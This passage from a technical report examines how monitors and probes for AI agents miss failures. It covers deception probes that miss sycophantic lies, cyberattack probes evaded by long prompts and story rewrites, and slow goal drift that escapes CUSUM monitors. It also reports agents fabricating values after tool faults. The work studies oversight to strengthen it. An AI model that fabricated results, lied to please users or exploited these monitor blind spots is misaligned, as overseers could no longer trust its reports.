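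Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompt knowing how the test sets were built, an advantage developers rarely have. Even so, the generated examples often missed something. On one kind of instruction, probes trained on real examples of that kind reached an AUROC of about 1.00. Probes trained on generated ones leveled off at 0.84, and adding more of the same generated examples did not close the gap.

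Small omissions in a prompt can have large effects. Checkervarty also wrote a short prompt for each kind of failure, with one sentence describing the situation and one for each label. For most kinds, these worked nearly as well as the detailed prompt. For exaggeration, the AUROC fell by 0.23 because the short prompt left out a feature that the label depended on. A list of the kinds of failure the generator covers would include exaggeration with either prompt, so it would not show this difference.

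### Different kinds of lie

Deception probes show similar gaps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of truth or falsehood they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also did well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which the model tells to please the user, or what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying.

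Transfer in the other direction was even worse. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so a monitor built on it would usually score honest statements as more deceptive than lies.

Probes trained on every type did well on all of them, so the gap came from the training data rather than from a limit on what a probe can represent. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a somewhat different conclusion in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, advising developers to match probes to particular kinds of deception instead of seeking one universal probe. In their experiments, the universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108.

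The larger figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results. But their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance could achieve a similar gain. The two papers also conflict less than they seem to. The probes that Natarajan and colleagues studied are trained on a simple dataset with a pair of contrasting instructions, such as one to be honest and one to deceive. A single probe may detect many kinds of lie if its training data include them all, but few if it has to generalize from one such contrast.

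Whether a monitor trained on one kind of lie detects another can also depend on the model being monitored. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that transfer between sycophantic lies and the five types of truth was substantially better in base models, which have learned only to continue text, than in chat models. The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to separate sycophancy from other falsehoods in the model's activations. A developer would therefore need to measure transfer again after retraining a model.

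### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Some gaps in coverage concern the form of an input instead of its content. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. They also tested two kinds of disguised attack missing from the training data: known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and requests rewritten as stories.

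The table gives the share of attacks that each probe missed. The third probe also trained on long prompts.

| Attacks | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, trained on long prompts | Rolling attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (in training) | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Several turns (in training) | 63% | 36% | 29% | 26% |
| Long | 99% | 88% | 1% | 3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
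| Rewritten as stories | 48% | 43% | 36% | 42% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short attack barely affects the score of a long prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight in the average, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it gives each attack token 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 2,000-token prompt that is half attack, the attack gets 98% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same 1,000 attack tokens get about 5%.

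Training on long prompts almost eliminated these misses but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe reached a similar result without any long training prompts. It calculates a weighted average for each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest, so adding harmless code does little to dilute the attack.

Extra text gives such a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. The rolling probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, while the original attention probe flagged none. Some related designs that use the highest score of any single token did much worse, and one flagged 82%. A better design can make up for missing training data, but only when the developer knows what the data lack and can build a probe that the gap doesn't affect.

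The table also shows the difference between the two senses of coverage. The attention probe missed over a third of the attacks in multi-turn conversations, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed only 2% of known jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. The comparison isn't exact, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to judge the requests directly, also missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the stories.

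Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable design and diverse training data. The comparison with long training prompts supports this conclusion for prompt length. Training on those prompts may also have helped a little with stories and conversations, although a different alarm threshold could explain some of that improvement.

### When entirely synthetic training works

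Training only on synthetic data sometimes works well. In *Is Real-World Training Data Necessary for Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for unusual members of networks, such as fraudulent accounts. Their generator builds a network, gives its members attributes, and then adds anomalies. Some anomalies form unusually tight groups, as in a money-laundering ring. Others connect to the same few targets, have almost no attributes, or scatter their connections across unrelated communities.

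The researchers trained one version of each of four existing detectors on real networks and another on synthetic ones, then tested both on 14 real datasets. No detector's average AUROC differed by more than about 0.004 between the two versions. A new detector, trained only on synthetic networks, had the best AUROC on all 14 datasets and beat the best existing detector trained on real networks by an average of 0.054.

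This result is weaker evidence of coverage because the new detector receives a few labeled members of each network it is tested on, both normal and anomalous, and scores the other members by which group they resemble more. It therefore doesn't have to recognize an unfamiliar anomaly from synthetic training alone. An equivalent monitor for the invoice agent would need a few labeled failures from that agent.

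Some of the anomalies may also be artificial, even though the networks are real. Two of the citation networks contain exactly 150 anomalies each and two others exactly 600, which suggests that researchers inserted them. The new detector scored at least 0.96 on all five citation networks, but only about 0.64 on Reddit and 0.65 on a question-and-answer site.

The experiments show that variety in healthy data matters too. When the researchers removed one type of anomaly from the generator, average performance fell by 1.07%. Removing one type of network structure, which also changes the normal members, lowered it by 2.33%. For the invoice agent, this would mean varying suppliers, file formats and ways of completing the task, as well as the failures. These figures are averages over 14 datasets and can hide a much larger loss on one of them, so they don't show that any single type of anomaly is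 dispensable.

Earlier work on images shows that a generator can fail badly when it makes the wrong kind of anomaly. A common method creates artificial anomalies by masking, blurring or rotating normal images, and trains a detector to tell the altered images from the originals. Masking suits the detection of small product defects, while rotation suits the detection of a different kind of object. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that the method works when the altered images resemble the true anomalies, and that the choice of alteration can decide whether it works at all.

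They adjust the alteration automatically. They compare a collection of unlabeled images, which includes some real anomalies, with the normal and altered images combined. If the altered images come to resemble the real anomalies, the two collections should become more alike. They report significant improvements over methods with manually chosen settings on 41 detection tasks.

A developer could try the same with an injector, adjusting it until healthy and injected runs together resembled an unsorted store of the agent's runs. But as with training on such a store, the failures might be too rare to have much effect, because Yoo and colleagues' comparison counts every unlabeled example equally.

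### What kinds need to have in common

Training a monitor on one kind of failure can help it detect another kind that looks very different. For each kind, Checkervarty measured the direction in the model's activations along which positive examples differ from negative ones. These directions were nearly perpendicular for all three concepts, including high-stakes, where transfer was almost complete.

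A probe trained on one kind of failure can detect another even if their directions overlap only slightly. Suppose each kind lies 10 units from healthy behavior, and the cosine of the angle between their directions is 0.2, which puts them almost 80 degrees apart. Along the direction the probe learned from the first kind, the second is displaced from healthy behavior by 10 × 0.2 = 2 units. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the probe separates the second kind from healthy examples with an AUROC of 0.92.

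So the kinds of failure can differ from one another, as long as they all move the monitor's score in the same direction and by more than it normally varies. This fits the earlier result that a classifier learns a ratio between healthy examples and injected failures, because the monitor can't detect a failure that leaves that ratio unchanged.

A shared direction is more likely for some concepts than for others. The subject of a conversation, such as cancer treatment or a tornado warning, is often a sign that the stakes are high. But subject and style can't show that a reply ignored its instructions, because the same reply can be right for one request and wrong for another. This probably explains much of the difference between Checkervarty's concepts, though the study doesn't test it directly. Other factors also matter, since the Gemini results changed with the probe's design and the results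 for sycophantic lies changed with the monitored model's training.

For the invoice agent, loops and cascading tool errors both produce repeated actions, so training on one may well help with the other. An invented amount might not change the agent's actions, so a monitor has to compare the report with the invoices to catch it. It wouldn't learn to do this from examples of loops or tool errors. The developer would have to generate examples of invented amounts too, probably in several forms, because an agent that guesses after failing to open a file leaves different traces from one that never tries to open it.

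## How severe the injected failures are assumed to be

A generator can produce the right kind of failure at the wrong severity. If a script changes an invoice from $1,240 to $1,240,000, the invoice agent may reread the file, check the amount against other records or comment on it in the report, all of which would appear in its telemetry. If the script changes the amount to $1,260, the whole run will probably look normal. A list of failure modes would count both edits as the same one.

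Developers often set the severity of injected failures unintentionally. *AgenTracer*'s injector discards faults too small to derail the agent, and Storf and colleagues discarded scheming runs in which the agent didn't complete its side task. Both filters may favor failures that leave clear traces.

The assumed severity can affect the monitor's threshold, the weight it gives each signal and, if it accumulates evidence over a run, how much deviation it tolerates at each step. Changing the threshold can correct only the first of these.

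### One signal

Suppose a monitor reads a single signal that follows N(0,1) in healthy runs, and injected failures raise the signal by 3 standard deviations. If the training data has equal numbers of healthy and failed runs, the ideal classifier flags every run above 1.5, where the two densities cross. It misses 7% of failures that are as severe as the injected ones. If failures in deployment raise the signal by only 1 standard deviation, it misses 69% of them.

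The boundary follows from the ratio of densities that a classifier learns. For an assumed shift δ, with h₁ the healthy density and h₂ the density of injected failures,

log(h₂ / h₁) = δ · (x − δ/2).

This is positive when x is above δ/2. If the developer had injected 1-sigma failures, the boundary would have been 0.5. The monitor would then have missed 31% of the 1-sigma failures, but it would also have flagged 31% of healthy runs instead of 7%.

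Setting the threshold by a fixed false-alarm rate removes its dependence on the assumed severity. For any positive δ the score rises with x, so all these classifiers rank runs in the same order. If the developer allows 5% false alarms, the threshold is 1.645 whether the injected failures were mild or severe. The monitor then catches 91% of 3-sigma failures and 26% of 1-sigma ones. It misses most of the mild failures because their x values overlap with those of healthy runs, and no choice of training severity would change that.

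### Several signals

With more than one signal, the budget isn't enough. Suppose the monitor reads how long the invoice agent takes and how uncertain the model is about the words it writes. Both signals follow N(0,1) in healthy runs and vary independently. The injected failures are tool errors that raise the duration by 3 and the uncertainty by 1, so the log ratio is

3x₁ + x₂ − 5.

The monitor weights duration three times as heavily as uncertainty. Setting the threshold by a budget replaces the constant 5 but does not change the weights.

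Now suppose the agent makes up an amount. This takes the usual time but raises the uncertainty by 3 standard deviations, so the failure is almost as far from healthy behavior as the injected ones, which are √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations away. But it raises the monitor's score by only 3/√10, or 0.95, when the score is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in healthy runs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor catches 24% of these failures, compared with the 91% it would catch if all the weight were on uncertainty.

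The table compares four ways of combining the signals, all at 5% false alarms:

| Score | Injected failures caught, shift (3, 1) | Made-up amounts caught, shift (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from the injected failures | 94% | 24% |
| Equal weights | 88% | 68% |
| Distance from the healthy average, in any direction | 82% | 77% |
| Uncertainty only | 26% | 91% |

The learned weights are the best possible for the injected failures, but equal weights do nearly as well on them and far better on the made-up amounts. A developer who doubts the generator's severities could reasonably choose equal weights and accept slightly worse performance on the injected failures.

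The weights depend only on the proportions between the signals, so injected failures with shifts of (6, 2) or (1.5, 0.5) would produce the same weights. Exaggerating every signal by the same factor therefore does no harm once a budget sets the threshold. However, severe failures often shift the signals in different proportions than mild ones. The invoice agent takes much longer if the file reader crashes repeatedly, but no longer than usual if the reader drops a few lines. A mild version of a familiar failure can therefore resemble a kind of failure that the generator never produced.

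### Small deviations that persist

Some failures barely affect any single step but continue for many steps. Slow goal drift, which agent monitors tend to miss, can be like this. A monitor can look for such failures by adding up deviations over time, and the standard way to do this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for industrial quality control in 1954. After each step t, the monitor updates a running total:

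S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when its running total exceeds a threshold h. At each step, it adds the deviation minus an allowance k, and sets the total to zero if the result is negative. Suppose k = 1, h = 5, and five successive steps deviate by 0.4, 2.3, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.4. The totals after each step are 0, 1.3, 2.1, 3.7 and 5.1, so the last step sets off the alarm. In a healthy run, the deviations average 0, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

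The allowance is usually half the shift the developer expects. Each addition to the total is then proportional to the log ratio δ(x − δ/2), so the monitor adds up evidence for a shift of the assumed size. The documentation for the statistics software SAS describes a common way to choose k and h together, which is to make the average number of steps before an alarm long for a healthy process and short for a shift of a chosen size.

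For independent, normally distributed measurements, a formula known as Siegmund's approximation gives this average as

(exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166.

Here μ is the actual shift, and the constant 1.166 allows for the total overshooting the threshold on the step that crosses it. With k = 1 and h = 5, a 2-sigma shift gives Δ = 1 and b = 6.166, and the formula yields about 6 steps. A 0.5-sigma shift gives Δ = −0.5, so the total falls by 0.5 per step on average and crosses the threshold only through a run of chance deviations, which takes about 940 steps.

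Tuning the monitor for 0.5-sigma shifts lowers the allowance to 0.25, and h then has to rise to about 18 to keep false alarms equally rare. The first two rows of the table compare these monitors, and the other two rows repeat the comparison with a looser limit on false alarms:

| Shift the monitor is tuned for | Average steps to a false alarm | Steps to catch a 2-sigma shift | Steps to catch a 0.5-sigma shift |
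|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 113,000 | 6 | 940 |
| 0.5 sigma | 113,000 | 11 | 68 |
| 2 sigma | 3,900 | 4 | 166 |
| 0.5 sigma | 3,900 | 7 | 42 |

One false alarm in 113,000 steps is stricter than many developers need. If an agent's runs last 200 steps and the developer can accept false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, a limit of one in 3,900 steps is enough. Tuning the monitor for the wrong shift makes it almost 14 times slower to detect the small shift under the strict limit, and 4 times slower under the loose one.

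Underestimating the severity of failures does less harm than overestimating it. Under either limit, a monitor tuned for small shifts takes not quite twice as long to catch a large shift as one tuned for large shifts, so it is safer to assume milder failures when in doubt. The exact numbers would differ for a real agent because consecutive steps of a run tend to resemble each other. Chance deviations therefore persist and cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

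### Faults in building chillers

Some of the clearest evidence on severity comes from a 90-ton chiller, a machine that cools water for large buildings. Engineers deliberately introduced faults, for instance by plugging condenser tubes or removing refrigerant, each at four levels of severity. The machine and the kind of fault stay the same across the levels, so if a detector fails on the mild ones, severity is the reason.

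Jin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*, trained a neural network on healthy data and the severest level of six faults. The network classified new data at that level well. One level down, it confidently recognized three of the six faults. Two levels down, it included the right fault among its likely diagnoses in two cases and classified three of the others as healthy. At the slightest level, it diagnosed none of the six correctly and classified at least half of them as healthy, often with high confidence. Data from the slightest faults often lay closer to healthy data than to data from severe versions of the same faults.

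The researchers tried to recover the missed faults by measuring the network's uncertainty. They switched off a random tenth of its internal units, recorded the answer, and repeated this 100 times. If the answers for a fault varied a lot, they added that fault to the list of possible diagnoses. The right fault then appeared on the list in all 12 cases at the two mildest levels. But for the slightest refrigerant leaks and condenser fouling, the list included four of the seven possible states, one of them "healthy", so it narrowed the search only a little.

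Part of the problem was the alarm threshold. In *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) again trained only on healthy data and the most severe faults, but compared two ways of raising an alarm. One picks the most likely label, which puts the boundary midway between healthy data and severe faults. The other sets the threshold from healthy data, allowing false alarms on about 1% of it. For random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, the second method raised detection of the milder faults by about 15 percentage points.

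The researchers also tested on a dataset of white wines, treating the best wines as healthy and lower ratings as increasingly severe faults. The improvement was about 35 points with a budget of 10%. Under the likeliest-label rule, adding trees to the forest even reduced detection of the slightest faults, because some trees detected them poorly and pulled down the average.

These results agree with the calculation for one signal. But even with the budget, the classifiers still missed about half of the mildest chiller faults. The chiller data contain 16 measurements, so the classifiers may have missed some of these faults by weighting the measurements wrongly. They may have missed the rest because the readings overlapped with those from healthy operation, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

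Training on severe faults was still better than training on no faults. Jin and colleagues compared their classifiers with one-class models, which had some help because the severest faults were used to choose their settings. An autoencoder also caught about half of the slightest chiller faults but did far worse than the classifiers at the other three levels. On the wine data, the classifiers caught at least 20 percentage points more at every level. A developer who can inject only severe failures should probably still use them if milder ones affect roughly the same signals. That seems to hold for the chiller, where the measurements generally move further from healthy operation as a fault worsens.

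### Predicting accuracy from synthetic errors

Injected errors can also help estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels, where accuracy can't be measured directly. Their severity matters just as much here. The classifier's owner deliberately damages labeled data, measures how far accuracy falls, and learns to predict the drop from signs that require no labels.

*Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) describes a method that learns when to warn that a classifier's accuracy has dropped. It learns from typical data errors, which the user specifies in a program. The method was reliable in most cases and beat several simpler methods even when the data contained errors that the program had not specified. In *JENGA*, a tool for studying the effects of data errors, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann write that real errors often come from bugs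 in the code that prepares the data or from unexpected changes in an outside source's format.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, ran a harder test with image classifiers. They fitted predictors on photographs with synthetic corruptions, whose strength they could control, and then applied them to images that differed from the training photographs for other reasons, such as sketches and video frames. Their best predictor uses the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen label:

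difference of confidences = average confidence on the original images − average confidence on the new images.

If average confidence falls from 85% to 65%, a regression fitted on the synthetic corruptions converts that 20-point difference into an estimated drop in accuracy. The table gives results averaged over 12 networks, in percentage points. "Average confidence" means taking the classifier's confidence as its accuracy.

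| New images | Average drop in accuracy | Error using average confidence | Error using difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other synthetic corruptions | 33 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Natural changes | 23 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Photographs collected to fool a classifier | 87 | 47.6 | 38.9 |

The predictor transferred well from synthetic corruptions to natural changes, which were somewhat milder on average. It failed on photographs collected to fool a classifier, where accuracy dropped far more than in typical training examples. Those photographs also differ in kind from corrupted ones, so severity alone may not explain the failure. Fitting the predictor on natural changes instead reduced its error on those photographs to 29.3 points, still very large.

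The more worrying result came from a rival method based on the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are. It tied for first on unfamiliar synthetic corruptions, with an error of 3.9 points, but on natural changes it did worse than the average-confidence method, which requires no fitting. A developer who tested only on synthetic corruptions couldn't have told the good predictor from the bad one.

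The confidence method's advantage also shrank or disappeared for networks trained on corrupted images. Guillory and colleagues suggest that such networks react unusually to the corruptions used for fitting. An AI system that has learned to handle a developer's injected faults could cause the same problem, because its reactions to those faults would no longer indicate how it reacts to other faults.

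### Cut-off data and locked files

A fault that looks mild in the monitored signals can lead an agent to behave worse than an obvious fault would. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of tool fault. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one and classified the run as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result), or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

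Across 2,100 runs with faults, the results depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with partial data, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The table looked plausible and came with no error message, so the missing data was harder for the agent to detect than if a file had failed to open.

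To isolate the effect of the returned content, the researchers injected faults at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. The size of the effect varied by model, with partial data raising fabrication from 0% to 25% for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 33% to 37% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

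Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their analysis gives this limited support, because fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%. Most of the variation comes from something else, perhaps the task or chance. The comparison between partial data and denials is much stronger evidence, since it holds the rest of the fault constant.

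A denial usually looks more severe than partial data in the monitored signals, because it produces an error flag and often leads to repeated calls. Partial data may change neither signal. A developer who injects mostly denials and timeouts, which are easy to script, would teach a monitor to weight the error flag heavily. That monitor would then resemble the one that relied on duration and missed the made-up amounts.

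The researchers' own monitor had this kind of gap. It combined a second language model, which began reviewing steps once an error had appeared, with a program that checked the final answer against the tool outputs. Overall, it reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the monitor did not act in 224 of 324 runs. The final-answer check couldn't help much either, because when the agent receives only half of the rows, a total computed from them still agrees with the tool output.

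Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication after denials from about 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't follow such an instruction if it hasn't noticed that data is missing. Writing out their reasoning before acting seemed to help agents notice the missing data, since fabrication with partial data rose to 52% when the researchers removed that step.

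### Training on a range of severities

The obvious remedy is to inject failures of varying severity. In *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) varied the share of their mild-fault data available for training from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. Even a small amount greatly improved detection of mild faults, and detection of severe ones stayed nearly perfect. They set the thresholds by a false-alarm budget, so the mild examples must have changed how the classifiers ranked the data, and the improvement didn't simply come from a lower threshold.

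When a monitor uses a single signal, mild examples can't improve how it ranks runs. Suppose half of the injected failures in the earlier example shift the signal by 3 sigma and the other half by 1. The boundary moves from 1.5 to 1.05, and the monitor now misses 52% of the 1-sigma failures instead of 69%, but it also flags 146 of every 1,000 healthy runs instead of 67. Lowering the threshold to 1.05 would have given exactly the same result without injecting any mild failures. When real failures are rare, the harm from the extra false alarms may outweigh the benefit of the extra detections.

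Mixing severities hurts detection less when the monitor accumulates evidence over time. A developer can run two CUSUM totals side by side, one tuned for 2-sigma shifts and one for 0.5-sigma shifts. To keep the combined false alarm rate at one in 3,900 steps, the developer sets each total's threshold to allow about one in 7,800. By Siegmund's approximation, the pair catches the large shift in at most 4.3 steps on average and the small one in at most 47. A monitor tuned only for the shift that occurs would take 4.0 steps for the large shift and 42 for the small one.

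Jin and colleagues also propose sending a human reviewer the apparently healthy cases that a group of classifiers is least certain about. They found that the distance between the group's average score and the threshold was a better measure of uncertainty than the disagreement among its members. But the apparently healthy cases closest to the threshold are those with the highest scores, so reviewing them is equivalent to lowering the threshold and takes the reviewer as much time. It can still be useful if crossing the original threshold stops the agent, while crossing only the lower one adds the run to a list for later.

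Mild injected failures also have less reliable labels. Kaynar and colleagues' partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied to a call, for example because the database had returned only one row. A monitor trained with those runs labeled as failures would learn to flag healthy behavior. Comparing the tool's output before and after the injection would catch such cases. Discarding every run where the agent still succeeds would also remove them, but would bring back the bias toward severe failures.

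Anyone training a failure monitor has to decide which problems are too mild to count as failures. For a second dataset of 88,702 photographs of retinas, Jin and colleagues counted the mildest grade of eye disease as healthy because it doesn't require a referral. Similarly, agent developers may not want to count every repeated call as a failure. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer 7% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. A monitor trained to treat every repeated call as a mild failure would mostly interrupt agents that had noticed the problem and were going to report it.

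## Monitors fitted on healthy runs and tested on failures nobody injected

A one-class monitor needs only healthy runs, both to learn what is normal and to set its threshold. Its main appeal is that it can't learn the wrong kinds or severities of failure, because it never trains on failures.

The method still relies on two assumptions. The first is that failures look unusual in the signals the monitor reads. If the invoice agent makes up a plausible amount for the ninth invoice, its run may look more normal than one in which the agent reports a missing file. The second is that healthy behavior stays the same. If the company moves the agent to a new language model, every healthy run may look unusual to the old monitor.

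Dubey tested both assumptions in a single-author preprint that covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents ran on three small open models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey says in the introduction that 770 of the runs came from live agents using real tools, but describes all of the runs that way in a later section. Most of the failures are injected.

### Predicting the next step

Dubey's main monitor predicts each step's telemetry with an echo-state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only the final layer is trained, so fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a recurrent network whose connections are all trained.

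The monitor handles the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the agent's actions as three separate channels. In each channel it takes the largest squared prediction error of any measurement, relative to the errors in healthy runs, and averages it over several random networks. A CUSUM total for each channel then adds up these errors, as in the calculation for small persistent shifts, and the run's score is the highest of the three totals. If the monitor averaged all 43 measurements instead, a change in the four uncertainty measurements could easily go unnoticed. This way of combining errors matters more than the choice of network. When Dubey gave a fully trained recurrent network the same three totals, that network beat the echo-state network.

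### Detection by failure mode

The monitor caught some kinds of injected failure much more often than others. The table gives the range across the nine datasets that Dubey uses for this comparison, not all of which contain every kind:

| Injected failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt goal drift | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
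| Malformed tool output | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

The first three change what the agent does, while the last two change what it reads. Dubey found a similar split on ATBench, the set of agent runs that language models wrote and people checked. There the monitor caught 51% of runs where the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those where it gave inaccurate information.

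To close this gap, Dubey added nine measurements of the tool results, such as whether a result is valid JSON (a common data format) and whether it is relevant to the query. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% when the new measurements could trigger a separate alarm, and to 45% when they shared one limit on false alarms with the old ones. One of the nine perfectly separates the injected off-topic documents from healthy results. Naturally occurring retrieval errors may be subtler than the injected ones, so the improvement could be smaller in practice.

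In one version of the monitor, Dubey combined the echo-state network with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step lies from the healthy average, adjusted for the measurements' usual spread and correlations. A logistic regression trained on injected failures set the weights of the two parts. The combination had a slightly higher average AUROC than either part alone (0.826, against 0.802 and 0.807), but on seven of eight datasets it did no better than the stronger part. It is mainly useful when a developer doesn't know which part suits the agent.

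### How long a run continues after the onset

The echo-state monitor needs time to accumulate evidence. On 1,002 injected failures, Dubey compared its detection rate with that of Mahalanobis distance, which scores each step without using earlier ones. The echo-state monitor's rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

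The time left in a run after the failure's onset also explains most of the difference in detection rates between two of the agents. The monitor caught 57% of failures on a Qwen model but only 38% on Gemini. Runs typically ended eight steps after the onset on Qwen and four steps after it on Gemini. Among failures with similar time left, the monitor caught 56% on Qwen and 53% on Gemini.

Monitors miss slow goal drift even in long runs. Suppose the invoice agent's text moves away from the subject of invoices by 0.1 standard deviations per step, and the monitor predicts that each step will resemble the last. After 40 steps, the text has moved by 4 standard deviations. If the squared prediction error averages 1 in healthy runs, the drift raises that average to only 1.01, whereas a sudden jump of the same total size would raise it to 17 for one step. CUSUM can add up small excesses, but it subtracts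 an allowance at each step, and any practical allowance is larger than this excess, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

In Dubey's tests, the monitors that measured surprise at individual steps all missed slow drift. Only a measure of the run's consistency with itself detected it, and only weakly. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) reports the same weakness in a different one-class method. That method classified up to 96% of runs correctly on one dataset and 90% on another, but runs with subtle drift overlapped with healthy ones. A supervised classifier also missed the runs with subtle drift.

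### Eleven organic failures

Dubey also collected 30 runs with no injected failures, at a high temperature of 0.9 to make the agents' behavior more varied. Eleven of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three, it made up a count, and in one, it gave an answer that its retrieved documents didn't support.

With their existing calibration, the behavioral monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Overall, they ranked the failures no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.42. The higher temperature had changed healthy behavior too. Even with a baseline built from runs at the same temperature, 36% of healthy runs set off an alarm, so Dubey doesn't treat the detections as evidence that the monitor works.

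With 11 failures and 19 healthy runs, a monitor that scored runs at random would get an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of such tests. The results therefore make it unlikely that the monitors rank failures like these well, but they don't show that the monitors rank organic failures backwards. The scores may also be low because most of the failed runs stopped early, which gave a running total less time to grow.

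The organic failures included no loops or cascading tool errors, so the test can't show whether the good results on injected loops carry over to organic ones. It does show that organic failure modes can differ from the ones researchers choose to inject.

Dubey ran a second study to get firmer evidence on fabrication, and fixed its design and analysis before collecting data. The plan required at least 10 fabrications, but 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey makes no claim about how well the monitors detect fabrication. Failures to answer were much easier to detect. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call caught all seven without a false alarm.

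### Moving a monitor to another agent

Changing the language model had an even larger effect than changing the temperature. Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs of a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and plan of injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and 75% of healthy runs set off an alarm. After Dubey recalibrated the monitor on the Llama agent's healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

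The failures were therefore detectable, and the outdated baseline was the problem. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms but couldn't have fixed the ranking. Switching from the Qwen model to a smaller one in the same family also reduced the monitor's performance to chance. That result is harder to interpret, because even a fresh baseline reached only 0.556 on the smaller model.

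Smaller changes can do less damage. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for multi-agent applications, reports a test in which an agent in the application changed. Detection fell from 95% to 90%, and false alarms rose from 25% to 27%. A developer could test for this by running the old monitor on healthy runs after each update, but would need another way to confirm that those runs were healthy.

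On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, the monitor's ranking of runs performed better than its alarm threshold. Dubey used 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The monitor's design was unchanged, but it is unclear from the paper whether its baseline was new. The AUROC was 0.745, but at a false-alarm budget of 5% the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch.

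Most of these failures left the monitor too little time to catch them, because 61% of the runs ended within three steps of the onset. Only 53 runs had nine or more steps left after the onset. The monitor caught 51% of those, or about 27 runs, which made up most of the roughly 37 it caught in total.

### Checks that need no baseline

For some failures, a program can verify the result directly. Dubey wrote one check that recomputes the total an agent reports from the tool results it received, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. The table compares them with the behavioral monitor on the same runs:

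| Detector | Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | False alarms | Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Behavioral monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

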